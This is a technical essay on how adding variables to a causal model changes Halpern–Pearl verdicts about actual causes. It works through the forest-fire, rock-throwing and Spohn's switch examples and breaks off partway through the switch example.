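# How adding variables to a causal model changes Halpern–Pearl verdicts about actual causes

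## Causal models, the three definitions, and what it means to add a variable conservatively

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other. "The faulty brakes caused last night's crash" is a claim of actual causation, while "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. The claim about the crash can be true or false regardless of whether faulty brakes tend to cause crashes. Courts need such claims when they assign liability, and philosophers have argued since David Hume about what makes them true.

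The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a mathematical definition of actual causation in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005. Halpern proposed a simpler replacement in 2015. Under all three, a verdict holds only relative to a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that fix the value of each one given the others. Two models of the same story can therefore yield opposite verdicts. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because they think it moves the dispute to the right question, namely which model better represents the part of the world at issue.

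That defence is easy to accept when the two models have conflicting implications about the world, but harder when one just adds a variable to the other without changing any implication for the variables they share. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, asks when verdicts are stable under such additions and whether that stability is desirable. Both questions need exact definitions, which a simple forest-fire example is enough to introduce.

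### A forest fire in three variables

Lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and the forest burns down. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, models the story with three variables, each of which has the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: $L$ for lightning, $MD$ for the dropped match, $FF$ for the forest fire. These are endogenous variables, which means that the model's equations determine their values. A further variable $U$ is exogenous. It takes its value from outside the model and stands for whatever background conditions make lightning strike and arsonists drop matches. $U$ is a pair $(i,j)$ of zeros and ones, and the equations, as Fang (2018), in *The HP Definition of Actual Causality*, writes them, are

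$$L = i, \qquad MD = j, \qquad FF = L \lor MD.$$

This is the disjunctive fire, in which either the lightning or the match is enough to burn the forest. In the conjunctive fire, the forest burns only if both occur, so the last equation becomes $FF = L \land MD$. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the context $(1,1)$, lightning strikes, the match drops, and the forest burns in both versions.

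The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, not like equality in algebra. $FF$ takes its value from $L$ and $MD$, not the reverse. This matters when we intervene on a variable, which means we replace its equation with a constant and leave every other equation alone. Setting $L$ to 0 in the disjunctive fire leaves $FF = MD$, so in the context $(1,1)$ the forest still burns. Setting $FF$ to 0 in the same context leaves $L$ and $MD$ at 1.

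In general, a causal model $M$ has a set $\mathcal U$ of exogenous variables, a set $\mathcal V$ of endogenous ones, a range of possible values for every variable, and for each endogenous variable a function that yields its value given the values of all the others. Halpern and Pearl mostly work with finite, acyclic models. Acyclic means that one can order the endogenous variables so that none of them influences an earlier one; solving the equations in that order then gives exactly one solution per context. The notation

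$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec Y\leftarrow\vec y]\,\varphi$$

means that in context $\vec u$ the statement $\varphi$ is true once an intervention has set the variables $\vec Y$ to the values $\vec y$. Expressions of this form, and whatever "and", "or" and "not" build out of them, are the causal formulas.

The choice of variables constrains the verdicts whichever definition is used, because only endogenous variables can be causes. The wood would not have burned without oxygen, but the model above has no variable for oxygen, so oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. Halpern and Pearl remark that someone analyzing fires on Mount Everest might well want to add an oxygen variable.

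### The but-for test and where it fails

The law's usual test asks whether the outcome would have occurred but for the event. In symbols, $X=x$ is a but-for cause of $\varphi$ in $(M,\vec u)$ if both actually happened and some other value $x'$ of $X$ would have prevented $\varphi$:

$$(M,\vec u)\models X=x\land\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad (M,\vec u)\models[X\leftarrow x']\neg\varphi .$$

In the conjunctive fire, the lightning and the match both pass the test, because removing either one would prevent the fire. In the disjunctive fire, each is enough to burn the forest down, so neither passes, because the fire would still occur without it. The test also fails under preemption, where one process brings about the outcome before a second, sufficient process can. Hitchcock writes that people have known since at least 1925 that the test is inadequate.

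Halpern and Pearl fix the but-for test by applying it under a contingency. If the arsonist had kept his match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, and this hidden dependence is the reason to call the lightning a cause. But if any contingency were allowed, we would find hidden dependence nearly everywhere, including on events that played no part in what happened. The definitions therefore limit the contingencies, and they differ only in how they do so.

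### The original, updated and modified definitions

A candidate cause is a conjunction of one or more events, $\vec X=\vec x$, and the outcome $\varphi$ can be any combination of events. Each of the three definitions has three clauses, two of which are the same in all three definitions.

- AC1: the candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened, $(M,\vec u)\models(\vec X=\vec x)\land\varphi$.
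- AC2: the outcome depends on the candidate cause under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: the candidate cause is minimal, so that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match alone does.

**Original definition.** Split the endogenous variables into two sets. $\vec Z$ contains the candidate cause and, roughly, the process that leads from it to the outcome; $\vec W$ contains everything off to the side. AC2 then asks for a setting $\vec w$ of $\vec W$, which need not be the actual one, that meets two conditions. With $\vec W$ at $\vec w$, changing the candidate cause to some $\vec x'$ removes the outcome. And with $\vec W$ at $\vec w$ but the candidate cause left as it was, the outcome stays, even if one puts any of the variables in $\vec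 Z$ back to their actual values $\vec z$:

$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x']\neg\varphi,$$
$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x,\vec Z'\leftarrow\vec z]\varphi\ \text{ for all }\vec Z'\subseteq\vec Z.$$

This is the 2001 definition. In *Causes and Explanations*, the online copy of the 2001 conference paper, Halpern and Pearl (2013) present the second condition as offsetting the permissiveness of the first.

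The **updated definition** keeps the first condition and makes the second stricter. The outcome must also hold when only some of the variables in $\vec W$ take their values from $\vec w$ and the rest follow their own equations.

$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W'\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x,\vec Z'\leftarrow\vec z]\varphi\ \text{ for all }\vec W'\subseteq\vec W\text{ and }\vec Z'\subseteq\vec Z.$$

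Halpern and Pearl made the change in response to an example by Hopkins and Pearl about a loaded gun that nobody fires.

**Modified definition.** Here an analyst may freeze other variables at the values they actually had, and may not move them anywhere else. AC2 asks for a set $\vec W$ of endogenous variables, with actual values $\vec w$, and a setting $\vec x'$ such that

$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\vec X\leftarrow\vec x']\neg\varphi .$$

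A second condition would be redundant. If an intervention sets some variables to their actual values, every other variable keeps its actual value too, so the outcome must occur when the candidate cause keeps its actual value.

Under each definition, a triple $(\vec W,\vec w,\vec x')$ that satisfies AC2 is called a witness. Each event in a joint cause is called part of a cause.

The label "AC2(b)" has different meanings in different papers. It refers to the original definition's second condition in the 2001 and 2015 papers, and to the updated definition's second condition in the 2005 paper and in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2018). Only the names "original", "updated" and "modified" are unambiguous across the papers.

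In the conjunctive version of the fire example, in the context $(1,1)$, $L=1$ and $MD=1$ are both but-for causes of $FF=1$. Halpern shows that a but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, because $\vec W$ can be empty, which makes the contingency the actual situation. Each is therefore a cause under every definition. By AC3, their conjunction is not a further cause.

In the disjunctive version, we test $L=1$ under the original definition by taking $\vec W=\{MD\}$ and setting $MD$ to 0. Setting $L$ to 0 then makes $FF$ 0, which meets the first condition. Setting $L$ to 1 makes $FF$ 1, and $FF$ stays 1 when we reset $L$ or $FF$ to its actual value, which meets the second. The updated definition also requires $FF$ to be 1 when $MD$ follows its own equation. In that case $MD$ is 1, so the forest burns. The lightning is therefore a cause under both definitions, and by symmetry so is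 the match.

The modified definition does not allow this witness, because $MD$ can only be held fixed at its actual value, 1. Holding it there does not help, since the match then burns the forest with or without the lightning, so $L=1$ alone is not a cause. The conjunction $L=1\land MD=1$ is a cause, with the lightning and the match as its two parts. With $\vec W$ empty, setting both variables to 0 prevents the fire, and the conjunction is minimal because neither event is a cause alone.

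It sounds odd to deny that the lightning was a cause. Halpern answers in his survey slides, *Actual Causality*, that what people ordinarily call a cause is typically one conjunct of a cause under the modified definition. The modified definition also has the advantage of distinguishing the conjunctive fire from the disjunctive one, which have the same causes under the original and updated definitions.

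A numerical case in Halpern's 2015 paper pulls the definitions further apart. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, each company is a cause under the original and updated definitions, and under the modified definition only the pair is. If it takes 80, company A is a but-for cause, and company B is not a cause under the modified definition. Under the other two, B's status turns on what A could have dumped. B is a cause if A's range includes some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, and is not a cause if A could dump only 0 or 100. I find it hard to see why that should matter to B's

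 standing, given that A in fact dumped 100.

The definitions can nevertheless be ordered by strictness. Halpern proved that if $X=x$ is part of a cause of $\varphi$ under the modified definition, then $X=x$ is by itself a cause of $\varphi$ under both the original and updated definitions.

The proof uses the minimality of the joint cause. Let $X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n$ be a joint cause under the modified definition, with a witness that freezes $\vec W$ at its actual values and changes each $X_k$ to $x_k'$. To show that $X_1=x_1$ is a cause under the original definition, we add $X_2,\dots,X_n$ to $\vec W$, set to their new values. Changing $X_1$ to $x_1'$ then removes the outcome, because this is the same intervention as before. Now suppose we return $X_1$ to $x_1$, and perhaps some other variables to their actual values. If the outcome still did not occur, changing $X_2,\dots,X_n$ alone would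 be enough to remove it with everything else in the witness at its actual value, and the joint cause would not be minimal. So the outcome must occur, as the second condition requires. For the updated definition, the same argument applies to every smaller selection from $X_2,\dots,X_n$.

Fang reports that any part of a cause under the updated definition is a cause under the original one, and that causes under the original definition are always single events. Halpern and Pearl claimed in 2005 that causes under the updated definition are also always single events, but Halpern showed in 2008 that they can consist of several events.

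### Adding a variable without changing the old story

Careless additions can change a verdict. Suppose we add to the conjunctive fire model a variable $S$ for a trail of petrol that the match ignites, with $S=MD$ and $FF=(L\land MD)\lor S$ (the example is our own). The lightning was a but-for cause and no longer is. But the new model also contradicts the old one about the old variables, since a match without lightning now burns the forest. Halpern compares a legitimate addition to a better magnifying glass, which brings new variables into view while any setting of the old ones still leads to the same observations as before.

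His definition makes this exact. $M'$ is a conservative extension of $M$ if it has the same exogenous variables, contains all of $M$'s endogenous variables, and satisfies the following for every context $\vec u$, every old variable $X$ and every setting $\vec w$ of all the other old variables $\vec W=\mathcal V-\{X\}$:

$$(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w](X=x)\ \text{ if and only if }\ (M',\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w](X=x).$$

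An addition to the disjunctive fire model from Halpern's 2015 paper passes this test. Let $B=\neg L\land MD$, so that $B$ is 1 when the match starts the fire without lightning, and let $FF=L\lor B$. When $L=0$ and $MD=1$, $B$ is 1 and the forest burns. In the other three combinations, $B$ is 0 and $FF$ equals $L$, which is also the value of $L\lor MD$ there. The equations for $L$ and $MD$ do not change. Someone who could see and manipulate only the lightning, the match and the fire could not tell the two models apart.

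The definition requires the models to agree only under interventions that fix all but one of the old variables. Halpern's Lemma 4.3 shows that this is enough for every causal formula that mentions only old variables to have the same truth value in $M$ and its conservative extension $M'$, in every context.

The proof is by induction along the causal order. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the old variables, ordered so that none influences an earlier one, and consider any intervention on any set of old variables. No other old variable influences $X_1$, so fixing all the others at arbitrary values doesn't affect it, and the definition then guarantees that it has the same value in both models. For a later variable $X_j$, suppose that $X_1,\dots,X_{j-1}$ have the same values in both models after the intervention. Fixing them at those values doesn't change $X_j$. Fixing the variables after $X_j$ at arbitrary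 values doesn't change it either, because they don't influence it. Every old variable except $X_j$ is now fixed, so by the definition $X_j$ has the same value in $M$ and $M'$. Since the models agree on every old variable, they also agree on any formula built from statements about single old variables using "and", "or" and "not".

A first consequence follows in two lines; the derivation is our own. "$X=x$ is a but-for cause of $\varphi$" amounts to the formula

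$$X=x\ \land\ \varphi\ \land\ \bigvee_{x'\neq x}[X\leftarrow x']\neg\varphi ,$$

where the large $\lor$ runs over the finitely many other values of $X$. If $X$ and the variables in $\varphi$ are old, this is a causal formula over old variables, and by the lemma its truth value is the same in every conservative extension. But-for verdicts therefore never change, whether they are positive or negative. And since a but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, the lightning and the match in the conjunctive fire remain causes however many variables a modeller conservatively adds.

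The argument assumes that the old variables keep their ranges. Halpern and Pearl consider a version of the disjunctive fire with two arsonists, either of whom may repent and call the fire department, which would save the forest. They model this by giving each arsonist's variable a third value. Each dropped match then becomes a but-for cause of the fire, because the arsonist who dropped it could have called the fire department instead. The lemma does not cover this change, because it extends the ranges of old variables and adds no new ones.

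### Why the other verdicts can move

No such argument applies to the Halpern–Pearl verdicts. AC2 begins "there is a set $\vec W$ of variables in the model", and a larger model has more such sets. Adding $B$ is enough to change a verdict. In the context $(1,1)$, $B$ has the value 0. If we hold it at 0 and set $L$ to 0, the match has still dropped, but the route from match to fire is blocked, so the forest does not burn. This is a witness under the modified definition, so the lightning changes from part of a cause to a cause. The old model has no formula for this situation, because describing it requires an intervention on $B$.

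The match is no longer a cause, or part of one, under any of the three definitions. Under the original and updated definitions, the old witness set $L$ to 0, which made the fire depend on the match. The second condition must now also hold when $B$ returns to its actual value of 0. With $L$ and $B$ both at 0, there is no fire even though the match drops, so the witness fails, and no other witness replaces it. Under the modified definition, the match and the lightning were a joint cause. The lightning is now a cause by itself, so AC3, the minimality condition, rules out the joint cause.

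Halpern also describes a richer extension with three new variables, $A=L\land\neg MD$, $B=\neg L\land MD$ and $C=L\land MD$, and with $FF=A\lor B\lor C$. These mechanism variables record whether the fire came about through lightning only, the match only, or both. Freezing $A$ and $B$ at 0 makes the fire depend on both the lightning and the match.

| Disjunctive fire, context (1,1) | Event | But-for test | Original and updated | Modified |
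|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added variable | $L=1$ | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| | $MD=1$ | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| $B$ added | $L=1$ | not a cause | cause | cause |
| | $MD=1$ | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ added | $L=1$ | not a cause | cause | cause |
| | $MD=1$ | not a cause | cause | cause |

Under the modified definition, single-event causes are more stable than the table suggests, because they remain causes in every conservative extension. The old witness uses only old variables at their actual values, so by the lemma it is still a witness in the extension. A single event also satisfies AC3 automatically, because nothing can be removed from it. This derivation is also our own. Under the original and updated definitions, even a single event can stop being a cause, as the match did.

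Halpern defends the changes in the table by arguing that a modeller who includes the mechanism variables signals an interest in how the fire came about, while one who includes only $B$ signals an interest in whether it was due to the lightning. This fairly describes what modellers do, but interest alone cannot determine which extension to use. By symmetry, one could leave out $B$ and add $A=L\land\neg MD$ instead, with $FF=MD\lor A$. This is also a conservative extension of the disjunctive fire, but under all three definitions, the match is now a cause and the lightning is not. Choosing between the two extensions requires knowing something about the fire that $L$, $MD$ and $FF$ do not record, such as which flame reached the trees first.

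## Two rocks and one bottle: intermediate variables separate Suzy from Billy

The fire story leaves out which flame reached the trees first, but a story that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Ned Hall includes this kind of detail. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Billy's rock arrives a moment later and would have shattered the bottle if it had still been intact.

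This is a case of preemption. Intuitively, Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not. The but-for test does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it. The Halpern–Pearl definitions can give the intuitive verdict, but only in a model with enough variables.

### Three variables are too few

The coarse model has $ST$ for Suzy's throw, $BT$ for Billy's throw and $BS$ for the bottle shattering, with

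$$BS = ST \lor BT.$$

In this context, Suzy and Billy both throw. Apart from the names, the model is the same as the disjunctive fire model, so the verdicts are the same. Each throw is a cause under the original and updated definitions, but only the two throws together are a cause under the modified definition. Swapping Suzy and Billy leaves the equation and the context unchanged, so no definition that uses only these can distinguish their throws.

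The coarse model also fits a different story, in which the two rocks strike at the same instant. There it seems reasonable to call both throws causes, as *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) notes. To separate the stories, Halpern and Pearl add $SH$ for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and $BH$ for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

$$SH = ST,\qquad BH = BT\land\neg SH,\qquad BS = SH\lor BH.$$

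With both throwing, $SH$ is 1 and $BH$ is 0.

This fine model is a conservative extension of the coarse one. The equations for $ST$ and $BT$ are the same in both, so only $BS$ needs checking. Fix $ST$ at $s$ and $BT$ at $b$. Then $SH=s$ and $BH=b\land\neg s$, which gives

$$BS = s\lor(b\land\neg s) = s\lor b,$$

exactly as before.

Two other extensions, both our own variations, pass the same check. In the first, $BH=BT$ and $SH=ST\land\neg BH$, so Billy's rock arrives first. In the second, $SH=ST$ and $BH=BT$, with $BH$ now meaning simply that Billy's rock hits, so the rocks arrive together. All three stories share the coarse equation.

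### The verdicts in the fine model

Suzy's throw is a cause under the updated definition, and the witness from the coarse model, which sets $BT$ to 0, still works. If neither Suzy nor Billy throws, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole. If Suzy throws, $SH$ is 1 and the bottle shatters, whether $BT$ stays at 0 or follows its own equation, and whichever other variables we restore to their actual values. The same witness works for the original definition.

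To show that Billy's throw is not a cause, we have to rule out every possible witness. Halpern leaves part of this argument to the reader, but it is short because Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through $BH$. Every witness has $BH$ in either $\vec W$, the variables we hold at chosen values, or $\vec Z$, the variables we may put back to their actual values.

Suppose $BH$ is in $\vec W$. Its value is then fixed, so $BT$ makes no difference to the bottle. If the bottle stays whole when Billy doesn't throw, it also stays whole when he does, so the second condition fails.

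Suppose instead that $BH$ is in $\vec Z$. For the bottle to stay whole when Billy doesn't throw, the witness must make $SH$ 0. Now let Billy throw again and put $BH$ back to its actual value, which is also 0. Neither rock hits, the bottle stays whole, and the second condition fails again. Placing $BS$ itself in $\vec W$ doesn't help, because the outcome would then be fixed and wouldn't depend on Billy's throw. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause under the original definition. By the result Fang reports, it can't be a cause, or part of one, under the updated definition either.

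The proof also shows why the second condition requires the outcome to survive resetting any selection of the variables in $\vec Z$, not just all of them at once. The obvious witness for Billy sets $ST$ to 0 and puts everything else in $\vec Z$. If we reset $SH$ and $BH$ together, $SH$ returns to 1, the bottle breaks, and Billy passes. He also passes if we reset nothing. He fails only because we may reset $BH$ alone.

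The modified definition reaches the same verdict in a different way. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0 and set $ST$ to 0. Then $SH$ is also 0, so neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole even though Billy has thrown. We could not describe this situation in the coarse model, because there Billy's throw always breaks the bottle.

Billy's throw is not a cause under this definition, because $SH$ is 1 whatever he does. It is not part of a joint cause either. Any change that keeps the bottle whole must leave both $SH$ and $BH$ at 0. Since $BH$ is actually 0, we can hold it there without changing $BT$. Billy's throw is therefore superfluous, and AC3, the minimality condition, excludes it.

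| Both throw | Event | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model | $ST=1$ | cause | part of a cause |
| | $BT=1$ | cause | part of a cause |
| Fine model, Suzy's rock first | $ST=1$ | cause | cause |
| | $BT=1$ | not a cause | not a cause |
| Rocks arrive together | $ST=1$ | cause | part of a cause |
| | $BT=1$ | cause | part of a cause |

So when we move from the coarse model to the fine one, Billy's throw stops being a cause under the updated definition, and Suzy's throw becomes a cause by itself under the modified definition.

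The importance of the second change depends on how one reads "part of a cause". Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, follows a later suggestion of Halpern's and treats the phrase as a synonym for "cause" when he applies the modified definition to examples. On that reading, all three definitions agree throughout the table, and the added variables don't change Suzy's status, but Billy still stops being a cause under every definition.

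These changes come from adding $BH$, which records that Billy's process never reached its end. If we add only $BH$, with $BH=BT\land\neg ST$ and $BS=ST\lor BH$, we get all the verdicts of the fine model. If we add only $SH$, with $SH=ST$ and $BS=SH\lor BT$, the extension is also conservative, but none of the coarse verdicts change. We checked both cases ourselves.

### Whether the new variables assume the answer

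One could suspect that someone who already knew the right verdict chose $SH$ and $BH$ to produce it. Halpern and Pearl raise this worry first about a cruder device, a variable $BS$ with three values: 0 if the bottle stays whole, 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it, and 2 if Billy's rock does. Suzy's throw is then a cause of $BS=1$, because without it $BS$ would have been 2. Billy's throw is not a cause of $BS=1$. Halpern and Pearl write that this "borders on cheating", because one has to identify the actual cause before assigning the value.

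It also changes the question. If we ask what caused the bottle to shatter from either rock ($BS=1\lor BS=2$), both throws are causes again under the updated definition. We checked that the coarse model's witnesses still work.

Halpern and Pearl argue that, in cases of preemption, showing that one event rather than another was the cause still requires a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. They compare this to evidence in court. If two people fired at the victim from different sides, a lawyer who wants to blame one of them points to the side on which the bullet entered.

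*Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) makes a related complaint, that a model should not put "Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's", a fact about one occasion, on the same level as "throwing rocks at bottles breaks them", a causal law. CP-logic, a language for probabilistic causal laws, keeps the two apart. Its laws give Suzy's throw a 0.9 chance of shattering the bottle and Billy's 0.8, and a separate tree of events fixes whose rock arrives first. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) adds the practical point that if the equations encode the order, a small change to the story, such as letting Billy's rock arrive first, requires a new model.

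Halpern has a reply to this, which is that the context can determine who hits first. He doesn't write out the equations, but they are easy to supply. Let the exogenous variables include $R$, which is $s$ if Suzy's rock is the faster one and $b$ if Billy's is, and let

$$SH = ST\land(R=s\ \lor\ \neg BT),\qquad BH = BT\land(R=b\ \lor\ \neg ST),\qquad BS=SH\lor BH.$$

When $R=s$, these reduce to $SH=ST$ and $BH=BT\land\neg ST$, and the verdicts match those of the fine model. When $R=b$, the verdicts on Suzy and Billy are swapped. The two cases have the same laws and differ only in context.

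That handles the change of order, but not the other variation in *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, in which Suzy's rock arrives first but is too weak to shatter the bottle. There, the bottle would stay whole if only Suzy threw, which contradicts $BS=ST\lor BT$. No conservative extension of the coarse model can represent this, so the modeller has to revise what that model implied about its original variables. It seems right that adding a detail isn't enough to do that.

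### The same verdicts from a model with clock times

Halpern and Pearl also give a model in which no variable records whose rock did the hitting. They adapt it from an earlier analysis by Pearl. Suzy throws at time $t_1$, Billy throws at $t_2$, and someone finds the bottle shattered at $t_3$. For each time $t_i$, the variable $T_i$ says whether anyone throws, $H_i$ whether something hits the bottle, and $BS_i$ whether the bottle is in pieces. The same two laws hold at every time:

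$$H_i = T_i\land\neg BS_{i-1},\qquad BS_i = BS_{i-1}\lor H_i.$$

A rock hits if someone throws it and the bottle is still whole, and a shattered bottle stays shattered. The bottle is whole at the start, so the laws give

$$H_1=ST,\quad BS_1=H_1,\quad H_2=BT\land\neg BS_1,\quad BS_2=BS_1\lor H_2,$$
$$H_3=T_3\land\neg BS_2,\quad BS_3=BS_2\lor H_3,$$

with $ST=BT=1$ and $T_3=0$ in the actual context. Suzy's rock hits at $t_1$, nothing hits at $t_2$ or $t_3$, and the bottle is in pieces from $t_1$ on.

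Under the updated definition, Suzy's throw is a cause of $BS_3=1$, again with $BT$ set to 0, but Billy's is not. The outcome depends on Billy's throw only if the bottle is still whole when his rock arrives, so a witness must keep it whole until then, for instance by setting $BS_1$ to 0. But $H_2$ was actually 0, and if we reset it to 0 and keep the rest of the witness, the bottle is still whole at $t_3$, so the second condition fails.

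Under the modified definition, if we freeze $H_2$ at 0 and set $ST$ to 0, the bottle survives to $t_3$, so Suzy's throw alone is a cause. If Suzy throws, the bottle is in pieces at $t_1$ whether or not Billy does. Halpern says that nothing essential changes in this model, and these calculations support that. If we identify $BS_3$ with the old $BS$ and take $T_3=0$ as given, the model is also a conservative extension of the coarse one, since $BS_3$ then reduces to $ST\lor BT$.

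The equations apply the same law to whoever is throwing, and Suzy has priority only because $t_1$ is before $t_2$. I think this is the best answer to the objection that the model assumes the verdict.

The model also challenges the older idea that a preempting cause counts as a cause because it hastens or delays the outcome. Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether the bottle is in pieces at $t_3$, or to anything that follows from it. Halpern and Pearl imagine that Joe can't drink his chocolate cocktail on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken. He would have missed it at the same time and in the same way if Billy alone had thrown, yet Suzy's throw, not Billy's, is a cause of his disappointment.

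The other idea is the philosopher David Lewis's early proposal that a chain of events must link cause to outcome, with each event depending on the one before it. Here the chain breaks because the state of the bottle at $t_2$ doesn't depend on its state at $t_1$. If we set $BS_1$ to 0, Billy's rock hits and $BS_2$ is still 1.

### What a closer look can and cannot undo

Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw remains a cause in every conservative extension of the fine model. Its witness holds $BH$ fixed at its actual value, and by Lemma 4.3, a witness for a single-event cause still works in any conservative extension.

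The argument almost works for joint causes (the derivation is our own). AC1 and AC2 carry over to the extension. Only minimality can fail, and when it does, some smaller part of the joint cause is a cause by itself. So every joint cause in the old model contains at least one cause in the extension, possibly the whole joint cause. The two throws are a joint cause in the coarse rock model, so in any conservative extension at least one of them is a cause or part of one under the modified definition, although the coarse model doesn't determine which. By Halpern's result on strictness, any such throw is also a cause under the original and updated definitions.

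The argument fails for the updated definition because that definition's second condition must hold for all selections of variables. Adding a variable to $\vec Z$ creates more resets under which the condition must hold, so a witness that worked in the old model may fail in the new one. Billy's witness failed this way once $BH$ was in the model.

Non-causes have no protection under any of the three definitions, because to call something a non-cause is to claim that no witness exists, and a new variable can supply one. The move from the coarse model to the fine one supplied a witness for Suzy under the modified definition. A further addition can do the same for Billy. Suppose that a bottle shatters when hit only if someone is steadying the shelf it stands on. Billy leans on the shelf as he throws, and a friend steadies it whenever he doesn't throw. Let $N$ be 1 if the friend steps in:

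$$N=\neg BT,\qquad BS=(SH\lor BH)\land(BT\lor N).$$

Someone is always steadying the shelf, so $BS$ has the same value as in the fine model for every setting of the old variables, and the extension is conservative. If we hold $N$ at its actual value of 0 and set $BT$ to 0, the shelf is loose and the bottle survives Suzy's hit. Billy's throw is therefore now a cause by itself under the modified definition, and hence under the other two.

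The verdict is reasonable in this story, since Billy did hold the shelf. But adding an invented friend and wobbly shelf would satisfy the definition of a conservative extension just as well as adding real ones. The modified definition at least limits this problem, because conservative extensions can change whether a single event is a cause by itself only once, from no to yes. Under the updated definition, Billy's throw has now gone from cause to non-cause and back, and Halpern shows that such reversals can continue forever.

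### An extra path for Billy

Halpern uses the fine model to illustrate an addition that his definition is meant to exclude. Give Billy's throw a second way to reach the bottle:

$$BH_1=BT,\qquad BS=SH\lor BH\lor BH_1 .$$

(Halpern's printed equation has $BT$ where he seems to have meant $BH$, but the verdicts on the two throws are the same either way.) Billy's throw is now a cause under the original and updated definitions. With $ST$ set to 0, the bottle shatters exactly when Billy throws. Resetting $BH$ to 0, as before, no longer keeps the bottle intact, because $BH_1$ is still 1. Halpern calls this cheating, since Billy has gained a new way to break the bottle.

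The extension is not conservative, because the two models can disagree about $BS$ when the other four old variables are fixed. If both Suzy and Billy throw and $SH$ and $BH$ are set to 0, so that neither rock hits in the old sense, the bottle stays whole in the fine model but shatters in the enlarged model, where $BH_1$ is 1. The models disagree on two of the sixteen settings of $ST$, $BT$, $SH$ and $BH$, those with $BT=1$ and $SH=BH=0$. These two disagreements are enough for Suzy to lose the protection proved above. Under the modified definition, her throw is no longer a cause by itself, because $BH_1$ breaks the bottle whether or not she throws, and the two throws are again a joint cause.

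The same enlarged model is, however, a conservative extension of the coarse one. When only $ST$ and $BT$ are fixed, $SH$ and $BH$ follow their own equations, and the equation for the bottle reduces to $ST\lor BT$. The coarse equation $BS=ST\lor BT$ also allows us to read $BH_1$ as a second rock from Billy that lands together with Suzy's. So the charge of cheating holds only against someone who has already accepted the fine model, including the assumption that the bottle stays whole whenever $SH$ and $BH$ are both 0. A modeller who starts from the coarse equation can conservatively add either variables that stop Billy from counting as a cause or variables that keep him as one.

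## The switch, the lamp and the ranch vote: one equation, two mechanisms

The rock-throwing story includes whose rock arrived first, so a model without this detail is plainly missing something. An omission is harder to notice when the story seems to contain nothing beyond its equation. Halpern collects several such cases, which other philosophers had raised against the updated definition. He answers most of them with a second story that has the same variables and equation, but in which we would judge the causes differently. As in the coarse rock model, the equation and context are the same for both stories, so the modeller has to add variables to distinguish them.

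Halpern gives verdicts in these examples only for the updated definition. We calculated the verdicts below for the modified definition ourselves. Letters such as $A$ and $B$ mean different things in different examples.

### Spohn's switch

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn put this case to Halpern in an email in 2008. A bulb $C$ can draw power from battery $A$ or battery $B$, and a switch $S$ selects between them. At 0 the switch connects $A$ to the bulb, and at 1 it connects $B$:

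$$C=(\neg S\land A)\lor(S\land B).$$

Both batteries are in place and the switch is at 1, so $A=B=S=1$ and the bulb is lit. Battery $B$ is a but-for cause, because the bulb would go dark without it. The switch's position also seems to be a cause, since it connects $B$. Battery $A$ is disconnected the whole time, so it seems irrelevant.

Under the updated definition, $A=1$ is nevertheless a cause. The witness is $\vec W=\{S\}$ with $S$ set to 0, which makes the bulb lit if $A$ is 1 and dark if $A$ is 0. The definition also requires the bulb to stay lit when $A$ is 1 and $S$ is determined by its own equation. This condition holds because $S$ is then 1 and $B$ lights the bulb. The same witness works for the original definition.

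The modified definition allows $S$ to be held only at 1, where $A$ makes no difference, so $A=1$ is not a cause by itself. But $A=1\land S=1$ is a joint cause, because setting both variables to 0 darkens the bulb, while changing only one leaves a working battery connected. The disconnected battery and the switch position are therefore both parts of a cause, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

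To separate them, Halpern adds a variable for each route by which power can reach the bulb:

$$D=\neg S\land A,\qquad E=S\land B,\qquad C=D\lor E.$$

Substituting the equations for $D$ and $E$ into the last equation gives Spohn's equation again, so the extension is conservative. In the actual context, $D$ is 0 and $E$ is 1.

Battery $A$ is now like Billy's throw, because it can affect the bulb only through $D$, and $D$ was 0. The argument that ruled out Billy's throw therefore rules out $A=1$ under the original and updated definitions. For instance, the old witness sets $S$ to 0, which makes $E$ 0, so returning $D$ to 0 leaves the bulb dark even with battery $A$ in place. Under the modified definition, we can freeze $D$ at 0 and set $S$ to 0, which darkens the bulb. The switch position is therefore a cause by itself, so minimality removes $A$ from the joint cause.

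In Halpern's second story, $B$ is the switch. If $B$ is 1, the bulb lights when $A$ or $S$ is on. If $B$ is 0, it lights only when $A$ is on and $S$ is off. The mechanism variables for this story are

$$D'=B\land(A\lor S),\qquad E'=\neg B\land A\land\neg S,\qquad C=D'\lor E'.$$

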